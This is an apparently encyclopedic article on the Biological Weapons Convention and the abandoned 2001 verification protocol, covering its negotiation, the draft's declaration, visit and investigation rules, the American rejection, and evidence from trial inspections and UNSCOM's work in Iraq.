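# The 2001 anthrax letters and the abandoned verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

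## The Biological Weapons Convention and the attempt to add verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has never had inspectors or any other routine way of checking whether its members obey it. Between 1995 and 2001, the member states met in Geneva to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding supplement to the treaty, that would have added such checks. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and to open some of them to visits and investigations.

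The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator Donald Mahley said that the draft would do little to deter states seeking biological weapons and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. That autumn someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators in the United States, and five people died. In December, the US government asked the other treaty members to end the negotiations. No other country supported this, according to the Arms Control Association, a research organisation in Washington. The conference reviewing the treaty then adjourned for almost a year, as the BWC Fifth Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002) records.

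| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador chairing the talks, issues a complete compromise draft, the "composite text" |
| 25 July | The United States rejects the draft and says that no changes could rescue it |
| 4 September | *The New York Times* reports on secret American biodefense projects |
| 18 September and 9 October | Postmarks on the anthrax letters; the five victims die between 5 October and 21 November |
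| 19 November | The treaty's Fifth Review Conference opens in Geneva |
| 7 December | The United States proposes to end the negotiators' mandate; the conference adjourns until November 2002 |

### What the treaty forbids

The Convention has only fifteen articles and came into force on 26 March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), calls it the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Wikipedia's entry, *Biological Weapons Convention*, counted 189 member states in March 2026.

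Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins (poisons that living organisms make) of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also give up any weapon or delivery system designed to spread such agents. The article does not list forbidden germs. A vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria, but a state breaks the treaty if it grows them to fill bombs or keeps far more than any vaccine work could need. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers engineered germs that nobody had imagined in 1972. The drawback is that finding a tank full of bacteria does not establish a violation until someone works out what the bacteria are for.

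Nearly all the equipment, materials and knowledge used in biology are what arms control specialists call "dual use", meaning that they serve both peaceful and weapons work. Kenneth Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, wrote that a few kilograms of agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, that equipment in a single room could produce enough for a devastating attack, and that virtually all of this equipment has civilian uses and is found in almost every corner of the world. A government would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate plant and grow starter cultures into substantial quantities within days. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thought little of the protocol, but its supporters also acknowledged the problem. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg (2001), in *U.S. Stalls BWC Protocol Negotiations*, argued hard for the protocol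 but granted that biological weapons are difficult to verify.

Dual use also creates a conflict between two other articles. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons or to help anyone acquire them, while Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A fermenter for a vaccine plant would work equally well in a weapons plant, so a government can cite Article III when it refuses to sell one, and the buyer can object under Article X. Western states control such exports through national licences and coordinate their rules in the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that also covers chemical goods. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the opposition to these controls, which they regarded as discriminatory.

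### How the missing inspectors came to matter

The drafters left member states to detect violations themselves. A state that suspected another had to gather its own evidence, in practice through its intelligence services. It could then ask for consultations under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Ward calls this arrangement self-policing. It could not work well against the Council's five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union, because each can veto the Council's decisions.

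This was easier to accept in 1972 than it looks now. President Nixon had unilaterally renounced American biological weapons in 1969 (Rosenberg, *Allergic Reaction*), so the United States gave up little more by signing. The Soviet government generally did not admit foreign inspectors at the time. Genetic engineering, which would make new and more effective biological weapons conceivable, was only beginning to show its potential when the treaty came into force.

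The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, but it was also running a very large weapons programme in violation of the treaty. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, near a secret military biological facility, and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Other governments suspected a leak from the facility but had no right to inspect it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that there had been offensive biological work in Sverdlovsk. No procedure in the Convention had helped to bring about this admission. Ward reports that Russian diplomats at the protocol talks later repeated the tainted-meat explanation when the American delegation raised the case.

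Both supporters and sceptics of a protocol have cited Sverdlovsk. Rosenberg argues that a right to demand an investigation would have forced the Soviet government to refuse entry publicly, and that the attention might have slowed its later build-up. This is plausible but untestable. Ward takes Sverdlovsk as a warning that some of the states negotiating the protocol were themselves suspected of breaking the treaty and would have a say in designing the inspections. He names Russia first, then China and Iran.

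After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors with unusually wide powers began to uncover a biological weapons programme in Iraq. This programme and the Soviet disclosures helped persuade many governments that the Convention needed strengthening. So did the recent conclusion of a chemical weapons treaty that, unlike the Convention, provided for inspections.

### From voluntary reports to a negotiation

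Members review the Convention about every five years, and at the Second Review Conference in 1986 they agreed on a modest first remedy, called confidence-building measures. These are annual reports in which states describe such things as their biodefence programmes and their highest-security laboratories. The Third Review Conference added more forms in 1991. The reports are not legally binding, and in the early years most states did not submit them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 58 states that had reported at least once by 1993, out of more than 130 members, and only 12 that had reported in all seven annual rounds.

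Participation has since improved a good deal, with a record 113 reports in 2024. But the system was never meant to verify compliance. According to a transcript of an August 2025 meeting, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the head of the Convention's support unit reminded delegates that the reports are no substitute for verification. He also said that in a poll of about 60 national officials at a workshop the year before, only 7 per cent regularly read other countries' reports and 29 per cent never did.

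Members of the Convention decide by consensus, so any participating state could block a stronger remedy. In 1991 several governments wanted to open negotiations on verification, but the United States blocked them, arguing that checking compliance was extraordinarily difficult at best and that no international body could do it. As a compromise, the Review Conference set up an expert group, soon known as VEREX (for "verification experts"), to examine possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint only. Tóth chaired the group.

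VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as surveying scientific publications, collecting declarations and watching sites by satellite. Others required people on site to interview staff, inspect equipment, take samples or monitor a plant continuously. The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost and how it would affect research and trade secrets. They also heard about trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries involved reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality.

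The *Report* (1993) of the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, concluded that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was breaking the treaty, but that some combinations might do better and some measures would strengthen the Convention. Rosenberg calls this a positive finding on feasibility, and Ward calls it vague and inconclusive. The text supports either reading because it endorses some measures without saying that verification would work. This ambiguity is unsurprising, since every delegation, including the American one, had to approve the report.

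American policy changed in September 1993, when the Clinton administration announced that it would support negotiating new measures. *Washington and the BWC Protocol Negotiation* (2001), an editorial in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, described this as one of the administration's most contested decisions on weapons proliferation. According to Ward, the new administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought that a protocol could be useful without it, since more openness about biological work might deter some violations.

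Much of the later argument depended on what people meant by "verification". Broadly, it means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its treaty obligations. The US government used the word more strictly. According to Rosenberg, it counted a treaty as verifiable only if others could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat to the United States. Hardly anyone believed that a biological treaty could meet that standard. Dando and Whitby were members of a British university project that advised the negotiators. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (2024), they stress, as the project said in 2001, that the aim was to increase transparency and so, over time, confidence that states were complying.

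In September 1994, 79 member states met in Geneva for a Special Conference on the VEREX findings. They worked, as usual, in three blocs. The Western Group included the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Australia and Japan. The Non-Aligned Movement represented most developing countries, often joined by China. Russia belonged to the Eastern European group. The BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994) gives ten of the twenty vice-presidencies to the non-aligned and other states, six to the Western Group and four to the Eastern Europeans. Mahley, representing the United States, told delegates in his *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley* (1994) that ways of building confidence in compliance had to fit the particular weapon, an early sign of his later objection to borrowing from the chemical treaty.

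The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all members and separate from VEREX despite the similar name. Its task was to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, including "possible verification measures". The mandate had four parts:

- measures to promote compliance, which the Western states wanted most;
- existing and improved confidence-building measures;
- definitions of terms and "objective criteria", which Russia demanded as its price for agreeing;
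- measures to put Article X into effect, on which the Non-Aligned Movement insisted.

Ward, the source for this account of what each side wanted, thinks the last two parts doomed the talks from the start. His objection to the definitions has merit. In 1995 Russia proposed defining more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", and it later suggested threshold quantities of agents below which a facility would count as compliant. An exasperated Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had violated the Convention because it did not know what the words meant. The thresholds would have let a state keep a small stock for hostile purposes and still comply, which the purpose test in Article I prevents.

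Still, a state could want lists in good faith. VEREX had noted that many of its measures would need agreed lists of agents. Article X was also more than a distraction. Rosenberg wrote in 2001 that all sides accepted that poorer states needed some benefit, such as help with infectious disease, to make joining worthwhile. Ward's suspicions about motives reflect the view of one side in the negotiations. It is harder to dispute his procedural point that, under the consensus rule, any state that cared about one part of the mandate could hold up all the others.

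The Ad Hoc Group began negotiating in 1995, and the 1996 Review Conference told it to finish before the next one, due in 2001. Delegations put their proposals into a rolling text, with square brackets around whatever was in dispute. By the spring of 2001, the rolling text ran to 343 pages and was still full of brackets. Tóth had by then drafted a shorter text with compromises on the disputed points, the 218-page composite text that he issued on 30 March.

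## How the 2001 draft protocol would have worked

Tóth offered the composite text to break the deadlock. The rolling text, which still had about 1,400 brackets, remained the formal basis of the talks unless every delegation agreed otherwise. Rissanen (2001) reported from Geneva in *Chair's "Composite Text" Receives Mixed Reaction* that Tóth meant the compromise to leave "all delegations unhappy", which he took as a sign of balance.

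Under the draft protocol, states would have declared their facilities, and international staff would have visited some of them at random. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the staff or another government could ask questions, which might lead to a further visit. Investigations were for more serious cases, in which one state suspected another of breaking the Convention.

Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* summarizes the draft for the magazine *Arms Control Today*, and *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) compares the draft with the rolling text article by article. Pearson and colleagues supported the protocol and their judgments tend to favor it, but the two accounts agree on the main figures.

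### Declarations

Within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, a state would first have had to describe any offensive weapons programme it had run between 1 January 1946 and the day the Convention came into force for it. It would also have had to describe its defensive work over the ten years before the protocol. For Russia, as the successor to the Soviet Union, the period for offensive programmes ended in March 1975, so this declaration would not have covered the large illegal programme that continued after that date.

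Yearly declarations were due by 30 April and covered current work:

- national biodefense programmes, with a summary of their aims and research, and separate forms for the larger biodefense facilities
- maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens
- high-containment laboratories (the next safety level down) with more than 100 square metres of working area, if they had made vaccines or certain other products, or had genetically modified an agent on the protocol's list
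- containment facilities for plant pathogens, again above 100 square metres
- sites that did particular kinds of work with listed agents or toxins, such as producing and recovering them with specified equipment, or turning them into aerosols
- some plants that produced vaccines, other microorganisms or biological pest-control agents

Makers of antibiotics and similar drugs would have had to supply only general information. They would have been exempt from random visits at least until the first conference to review the protocol, due within five years of its taking effect.

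The list of agents was used only to determine what states had to report. It included six animal and eight plant pathogens, along with human pathogens and toxins. Some choices were compromises, such as listing *Brucella suis* but not its close relative *Brucella abortus*. Tóth also compromised on Russia's demand for definitions by defining a biological weapon in the words of Article I, which added nothing to the Convention.

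The draft included a weaker form of the thresholds that Russia had wanted. Biodefense facilities would report how much biological material they had held during the previous year and the most they had held at any one time. They would give these amounts in broad ranges, such as "up to 10 grams" or "10 to 50 grams". The reports would give other states some information, but the draft did not set a quantity below which a stock was legal.

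The size limits kept trivial cases out of the system. In an example from Pearson and colleagues, a biodefense programme consisting of one person who reads the scientific literature would have had no facility to declare. In *A Tough Call*, Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther considered the exemptions much too broad and the most serious defect of the draft. If fewer than ten biodefense facilities in a country met the criteria, the government would have had to declare only the largest 80 per cent of them, and it could have chosen how to measure size. A country with five such facilities could therefore have left one out. That site would have received no random visits and possibly no clarification visit, so a full investigation might have been the only way for inspectors to enter it.

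Pearson and colleagues defend the biodefense rules as a balance between countries with large programmes and countries with small ones. This is a reason to spare small programmes some paperwork, but it does not explain why a government should choose the measure used. By choosing between, say, staff and floor area, a government could influence which site stayed off the list.

States that failed to report would have faced penalties in three steps. A state whose first declarations were a year late, or whose annual declaration was six months late, lost access to other states' declarations. The Executive Council, the protocol's governing committee, then had to consider further measures. Two more penalties applied automatically once the first declarations were two years late or an annual declaration was one year late. According to Brugger, the sanctions included losing the right to sit on the council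 or to vote in the yearly conference of members. The existing voluntary reports carried no such penalties.

### Random visits

The draft capped visits of all kinds at 120 a year worldwide. Between 50 and 75 per cent of these, or 60 to 90, were to be transparency visits to declared facilities that the staff selected at random. Another 5 to 25 per cent, or 6 to 30, were to be assistance visits, which a state could request for help with its declarations or with technical matters. Clarification visits had no quota of their own and came out of the other two allotments. Because those could not fall below their minimums of 60 and 6, there could be at most 54 clarification visits a year.

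The draft also had rules for spreading the random visits among countries. No state could have received more than seven in a year, and every state that declared facilities would have received at least two in five years. No single facility could have received more than three in five years. Within these limits, a state's chance of a visit would have risen in proportion to the number of facilities it had declared. If 100 states had declared facilities, the guaranteed minimum would have taken 40 visits a year, a good part of the number available.

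If a state declared 200 facilities, all open to random visits, and received the maximum of seven visits every year, each facility would have a 3.5 per cent chance (7 in 200) of a visit in any one year. If each year's draw were independent, a facility's chance of at least one visit in five years would be about 16 per cent (1 − 0.965⁵), and the average wait between visits would be nearly 29 years. An undeclared site would have no chance of a random visit.

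A state with 20 declared facilities that received only its guaranteed two visits would have had at most a tenth of its sites visited in five years. A state with one declared facility would have received at least two visits there in the same period. Pearson and colleagues expected every facility to receive a visit "over time". This was possible, but for many sites it would have taken decades.

The draft protocol gave the host country at least 14 days' notice of which facility the team wanted to see and when it would arrive, and limited the team to four members. The team could normally bring instant cameras, voice recorders, protective equipment and personal computers, but only the host could operate the cameras, and it could refuse the use of the other equipment. The team could not take samples. If the host wished, the team could stay up to two days longer to give technical advice.

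The draft protocol required the host to give visitors enough access to do their job, but let the host decide the nature and extent of that access inside the facility. Steinbruner and colleagues point out that the host could remove information from the final report that it considered unrelated to the visit. It could also prevent other member states from obtaining the report.

A transparency visit was meant to increase confidence that a declaration was consistent with the site's activities, encourage complete declarations, and help the staff keep up with what such facilities did around the world. The visiting team had no mandate to certify that a facility was free of weapons work.

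### Questions about a declaration

If a declaration looked ambiguous or inconsistent, another state or the Director-General, the head of the international staff, could start a clarification procedure. If a facility was missing from a declaration, the Director-General could only ask the government to declare it. Another state could demand an explanation, but the government being questioned could choose between two procedures for answering.

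Under the draft, the process normally began with letters, followed by a meeting between the two sides if the letters did not settle the matter. If the meeting also failed, the Director-General could suggest that the government invite a clarification visit. If no invitation came within 21 days, the Executive Council could vote to impose a visit. The government could also settle the matter earlier by volunteering for a visit, though no state had to accept more than five voluntary visits in five years.

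Random visits needed at least two weeks' notice. Rosenberg, in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, wrote that this applied to all visits, but Brugger gives seven days for a clarification visit imposed by the council. The process was still slow, because the 21 days and the seven days' notice added up to four weeks, not counting the letters, the meeting and the vote. In a clarification visit, the host had the same rights over access as in a random visit.

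### Investigations and the voting rules

Any member state could request an investigation if it suspected a violation of the Convention. A field investigation would examine an area where someone had allegedly used biological weapons or where a suspicious disease had broken out, and a facility investigation would examine a particular site. The request would have to include details such as the approximate time and place of the suspected activity, and the Director-General would check that it did. If the request concerned a disease outbreak, press reports alone would not count as evidence.

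The investigation would then have gone ahead only if the 51-seat Executive Council allowed it. The negotiators had disagreed about how hard it should be to start an investigation, and Tóth's compromise set different rules for different cases.

| Requested investigation | Rule | Votes needed if all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of weapons on the requesting state's own territory | Proceeds unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
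| Alleged use on another state's territory | Proceeds unless a majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Proceeds unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Proceeds only if a majority approves | 26 in favour |
| Facility investigation | Proceeds only if a majority approves | 26 in favour |

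If a government reported that an enemy had sprayed anthrax over one of its towns, it could ask the council for an investigation. With all 51 members voting, opponents would need 39 votes to stop it, so 13 supporters would be enough for it to go ahead. If the same government also asked for an investigation of the foreign laboratory where it believed the anthrax came from, it would need 26 votes in favour.

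The difference made practical sense, because a state that wants to send investigators into a rival's laboratory might be looking for secrets or trying to embarrass it, whereas a state that invites them onto its own soil gives up some of its own privacy. But the rules were least favourable to the kind of case that had made governments want a protocol. Had they existed in 1979, an American request to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have needed a majority in favour, because the outbreak was on another state's territory.

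The draft counted only members "present and voting", so the numbers in the table fall if some members stay away or abstain. With 40 votes cast, 21 would be a majority. Where a simple majority decides, the larger side wins whether the council is voting to approve an investigation or to block it, so the difference matters only if the council is evenly split or takes no decision. In that case, an inquiry into alleged use on another state's territory would go ahead, but a facility investigation would not.

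In *An Impractical Protocol*, the former American delegate Zelicoff objected that 26 states together could block an investigation on another country's territory. Rosenberg defended the majority rule for investigating facilities. She chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, and a study by the federation had recommended the rule as the best way to prevent ill-founded investigations without discouraging justified ones.

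The distribution of seats gives Zelicoff's worry some substance. Africa had 11 seats, Latin America and the Caribbean 9, and West and South Asia 5. Together they had 25 and needed only one more vote for a majority, perhaps from one of the 7 East Asian and Pacific members. Eastern Europe had 7 seats, and the Western European and other states, the group that normally includes the United States, had 12. The Western states would have needed 14 votes from elsewhere to send investigators into a suspected weapons laboratory. But blocs do not always vote together, and a well-documented accusation might have split them.

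Once the council had allowed an investigation, investigators could move much faster than visitors. The suspected state would receive at least 12 hours' notice before they landed. For a facility investigation, the state would have to give them access to the site within 108 hours (four and a half days) of being notified. The team could have up to 25 members and stay for 84 consecutive hours. A field investigation could involve 30 people and last 30 days, with access to the area within 48 hours of the team's arrival. Longer stays would need the host's consent.

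The investigators were to begin with the least intrusive methods and go further only as needed. The host could use "managed access", such as covering sensitive equipment or limiting the team's time in a room, and could refuse to allow sampling during a facility investigation. The two sides would negotiate over access, but the host made the final decision. If it withheld something, it was expected to make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in another way.

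If a field team tracing an outbreak found that a nearby laboratory was directly relevant, it could not enter on its own authority. The council or one of the states concerned would have to request a facility investigation, which would then need the usual majority.

If the findings pointed to a violation, the conference of members could suspend the offender's rights under the protocol and recommend collective measures against it. It could also take the matter to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council. A government that had abused the right to request investigations could lose that right or its eligibility for the council.

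### The organisation, exports and cooperation

A new Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, with about 250 employees in The Hague or Geneva, would have run the system. All member states would have met once a year in a conference to set policy and approve the budget. An Executive Council would have handled requests and disputes between conferences, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would have processed declarations and carried out visits and investigations.

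The rules on exports were mild. Each government had to review its own controls, report on them within 180 days, and submit yearly export totals for four kinds of dual-use equipment, such as specialised fermenters. It also had to take whatever measures it considered necessary to ensure that buyers used such goods only for peaceful purposes. The draft contained no procedure for reviewing or overturning refusals to sell, which some developing countries had wanted. Rosenberg concluded that the export article gave critics of the Australia Group sympathetic language but did not change the Western states' practice.

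The draft's promises of cooperation were broader than its other provisions, but not much firmer. Members would have agreed to share technology for peaceful uses of biology and to help one another detect and control infectious disease. A 57-member Cooperation Committee would have monitored what they did and made recommendations to the council. A state that believed it was under biological attack could have asked the organisation for help, provided it also requested an investigation within 24 hours.

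Members would also have had to pass laws against biological weapons work by private individuals on their territory or by their citizens abroad. The protocol would have taken effect 180 days after 65 states had ratified it, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The 65 had to include a minimum number from each region, including nine from the Western European and other states. No particular country's ratification was required, although the talks in Geneva still needed consensus.

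### How it differed from chemical inspections

Much of this system came from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which had been in force since 1997. Pearson and colleagues found that the two systems had the same basic structure, apart from the chemical treaty's provisions for destroying existing weapons and weapons factories. Not everyone welcomed the resemblance. In 2010, Mahley called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

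Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are considerably more demanding than the draft protocol's random visits would have been. Under the rules for plants that handle chemicals on the second of the convention's three control lists, as Acts Online reproduces them, the inspectorate weighs the danger of the chemical, the characteristics of the plant and the activities there when deciding where and how often to inspect. It may inspect a site twice in one year, whereas the protocol allowed three visits in five years. Chemical inspectors can also take samples, which the protocol's visitors could not have done. The protocol's visits would have been equally intensive at every kind of facility, whatever the risk.

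The chemical system also covers far more sites. Britain had declared more than 550 plants at over 150 locations under that system, while several European governments expected to declare only tens of facilities each under the protocol. Challenge inspections, the chemical counterpart of facility investigations, are easier to start because they go ahead unless three-quarters of the chemical treaty's 41-member council vote to stop them.

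The protocol was stricter than the chemical treaty in a few respects. It set automatic penalties for failing to submit a declaration and spelled out a procedure for clarifying one, and the chemical treaty did neither. The chemical treaty had no fixed limit on the total number of inspections, but a lack of money could limit them. The issue of the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* that carried Rosenberg's article on American policy reported on the chemical inspectorate's budget crisis. In the first three months of 2001 its staff had worked at 16 industrial sites, and they had not yet been able to afford any inspections in the two lowest-risk categories of plant. The biological organisation would also have depended on a budget that its members approved each year, and its Director-General could have scheduled fewer than 120 visits.

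## Could visits have detected a violation?

A random visit under the draft protocol would have been short and rare, and the host would have controlled what the visitors saw. Critics concluded that such visits could not expose a weapons programme. Supporters mostly agreed that visits would seldom expose one, but still thought them worth having. The two sides disagreed about both the evidence and the purpose of visits.

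### What would count as success

The strict American standard that Rosenberg describes required detection with high confidence before a violation became a military threat. Zelicoff gives a lower minimum, which he calls "more probable than not". Under this standard, the protocol's measures would need at least a 50 per cent chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. He adds that no other country ever discussed it in detail.

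Zelicoff's test is considerably easier to pass than the other. A system that caught six violators in ten would pass it, but few people would call that high confidence. Both tests have a time limit, so evidence that took many years to accumulate might come too late to count.

Supporters had a more modest aim. Rosenberg wrote that the protocol was meant to raise suspicions or remove them, so that governments would know where to direct their intelligence services. On this view, a visit is useful if it makes cheating riskier or more expensive, even if it rarely catches anyone. James Leonard, a former American ambassador who had worked on the Convention itself in the early 1970s, defended this position in Congress on 10 July 2001. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), he conceded that even an intrusive protocol would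 not detect violations with high confidence, but denied that its deterrent value was therefore zero.

The US government had once described its aim in similar terms. Rosenberg quotes Mahley telling Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the Convention effectively verifiable, and that it wanted more transparency to complicate cheating. But in his Geneva statement of 25 July 2001, Mahley called uncovering illicit activity a central objective of a protocol. The statement appears in the State Department publication *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001).

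*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) objected that the negotiating mandate contained no such objective. The mandate did not state one, but it did include "possible verification measures", and it is hard to see what those would be for if nobody hoped to uncover violations.

### The American case and the replies to it

Mahley began by saying that in the United States alone, the facilities relevant to the Convention numbered in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and changed frequently. Edward Lacey, a State Department verification official, told the July hearing that a full list would have to include brewers, yogurt makers and many academic laboratories. Since no organisation could visit them all, the draft required states to declare only some of them, and the international staff would have visited a random sample of those. Mahley called this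 "twice-removed randomness". He also expected the great majority of visits to take place in the countries least likely to be building weapons, because most biological work goes on there.

Chemical inspections were easier, in his view, because the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Failure to declare such a plant would itself look suspicious, but an undeclared biology laboratory would not stand out in the same way. Zelicoff argued more generally that the methods used to verify other arms treaties help little with germs. Those treaties restricted things that inspectors could count, such as missiles, or see, such as nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. Inspectors could also measure the yield of an underground test and recognise chemicals that do not occur in nature.

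Lacey thought inspectors were very unlikely to find anything, because a government with a secret programme could keep it at an undeclared site, or hide it beneath legitimate activity at a declared one and clean up before the visitors came.

Pearson and colleagues answered that Mahley was counting the wrong sites, because the negotiators had aimed to cover the most relevant facilities, not every facility that might conceivably be misused. National surveys suggested that Canada would have to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy about 40, and the five Nordic countries about 50 in total. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide, so 90 random visits a year would reach 3.6 per cent of them. They noted that the chemical inspectorate's plan for 2000 was to inspect 8 per cent of the plants handling chemicals on its third and least restrictive list, and only 0.1 per cent of a much larger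 group of general organic chemical plants.

This comparison is selective. The same budget figures show planned inspections equal to 70 per cent of the sites for the first list, which covers the most dangerous chemicals, and 38 per cent for the second. If the protocol's declared sites were the most relevant ones in biology, it makes more sense to compare the 3.6 per cent with these figures.

Mahley was also unfair in calling the declared sites "almost randomly-selected", since a biodefense laboratory is plainly more relevant than a brewery. But choosing sites for their relevance does not help much if a violator knows the criteria and uses a site that doesn't meet them. Calling the selection almost random therefore understated Mahley's own case, because a violator could have picked a site with no chance of a visit, which random selection would have ruled out.

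There was no obvious way to avoid concentrating visits in the "wrong" countries. NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons threats, describes equal rights and obligations for every member as the golden rule of multilateral arms control. If the United States wanted inspectors in Russia or Iran, it had to admit them to American plants. Pearson and colleagues wrote that routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention directly affected fewer than 40 per cent of its members, and the United States had accepted this.

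Leonard questioned whether dual use was the obstacle. He said that the chemical and nuclear treaties also depend on what a state intends to do with its materials, and that both are reasonably well verified. He granted that biology was much harder. Lacey's stronger point was that weapons work can be small and have no distinctive features visible from outside.

Mahley also said that the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not provide useful, accurate or complete information. Pearson and colleagues replied that no inspection under any treaty gives complete information, and that incomplete information can still be useful. They argued that the protocol should be compared with the Convention as it stood, under which governments had to rely on press reports and on intelligence estimates that tend towards the worst case.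 They also cited historical research on weapons programmes before 1945, which found that mistaken beliefs about other countries had led some governments to start programmes of their own. If so, a visit that only reassured people about an innocent laboratory could have some security value.

### Trials with opposite results

The main American experimental evidence came from mock inspections that the US government held between 1994 and 1996. According to Zelicoff, teams went to vaccine production plants, university and medical school laboratories, and American biodefense sites. The inspectors were not familiar with the site or its staff. A realistic team needed industrial microbiologists, laboratory scientists, weapons experts and interpreters, which made the exercises expensive. The organisers tried several scenarios, including visits to build confidence, visits to check a declaration, and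 investigations of alleged weapons production and use.

Only the investigations of alleged use were robust enough to establish whether a violation had occurred. The visits for transparency and for checking declarations "failed miserably", in Zelicoff's words. After visiting legal facilities, inspectors had less confidence in them than before.

He gives several reasons. Legitimate vaccine and drug production looks almost the same as weapons production until the last stage. Even small laboratories rarely keep all their records of organisms in one place, so their declarations contain mistakes that can look deliberate. Laboratories also handle and store microorganisms in widely different ways, so it is hard to tell what is abnormal.

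Zelicoff admits that the exercises were far from exhaustive. He writes that the United States favoured challenge inspections, by which he means both field and facility investigations. But if the exercises produced clear answers only for allegations of use, they gave little support to either random visits or investigations of suspected weapons factories.

Other governments reported the opposite. Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits during the negotiations, most of them conducted by American allies. Half involved more than one country or had foreign observers. All the reports concluded that visits not prompted by an accusation would strengthen the Convention and increase confidence in compliance, and that the hosts could protect confidential information.

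Pearson and colleagues list 11 working papers on these trial visits, dated from July 1996 to December 2000; one, from Germany, covers two visits. Britain and Brazil tried a visit at a vaccine and serum plant, and Iran reported on one at a similar plant. Australia, Austria, Switzerland and the Nordic countries reported on production or pharmaceutical sites. Only Spain and Australia reported trials at biodefense facilities, the sites most likely to make governments suspect one another.

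The two sides were testing different things, which helps explain the contrast. The American teams had to judge whether an unfamiliar site was obeying the Convention. The other countries mostly tested the less demanding purpose that the draft protocol eventually adopted, which was to see whether a site's activities were consistent with its declaration. A cooperative host can satisfy visitors on that point fairly easily. The German report, which Steinbruner and colleagues quote, emphasised that visitors could obtain the information without checking any quantitative data. The American exercises also ended before the negotiators had a rolling text, so they tested general ideas about inspection, whereas several of the later visits followed rules close to those in the draft.

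Neither set of trials measured how often a visit would catch a real violator. The reports all concern innocent sites, which came to look suspicious in Zelicoff's account but not in the others. None of them describes an exercise in which the organisers planted a hidden programme for the inspectors to find. Each government also reached the conclusion that suited its existing policy, which is a reason for some caution about both conclusions.

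Outsiders could not examine the American evidence properly. Zelicoff says that the United States shared its trial results with the Western Group, but that a single National Security Council official held up their release until late in the negotiations, against the wishes of most agencies. Rosenberg points out that the United States never gave the negotiators an official report of any trial, although other governments did.

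The number of American trial inspections is unclear. Zelicoff writes of a series, but Smithson (2002) mentioned "the two US trial BWC inspections" in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Mahley told the July hearing that there had been no official practice visits at American pharmaceutical firms, because publishing the results would have revealed information about a firm to its competitors. Rosenberg thought that any new American trials would convince serious observers only if other countries took part and the organisers made a special effort to show that they were unbiased.

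### What inspectors found in Iraq

Both sides had an actual case to argue over, the inspections in Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) carried them out after the 1991 Gulf War under the authority of the Security Council. Its inspectors could go anywhere in the country without notice and demand any document. They conducted more than 70 biological missions, many of them to several sites. Even so, for over four years Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme, until it admitted to one on 1 July 1995.

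*Biological Inspections in Iraq* (Yang, 2014) explains how UNSCOM built its case against Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq presented as a commercial factory. Iraq had begun building the plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad in 1988, according to Stanford University Press' *Annotation for Germ Gambits*. The inspectors could make their case without finding a weapon there, because they noticed that Iraq had tried to buy equipment that did not fit the plant's stated purpose and had bought extremely large quantities of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Leonard told Congress that the Iraqis explained the quantity by saying someone had mistakenly added a zero to the purchase order.

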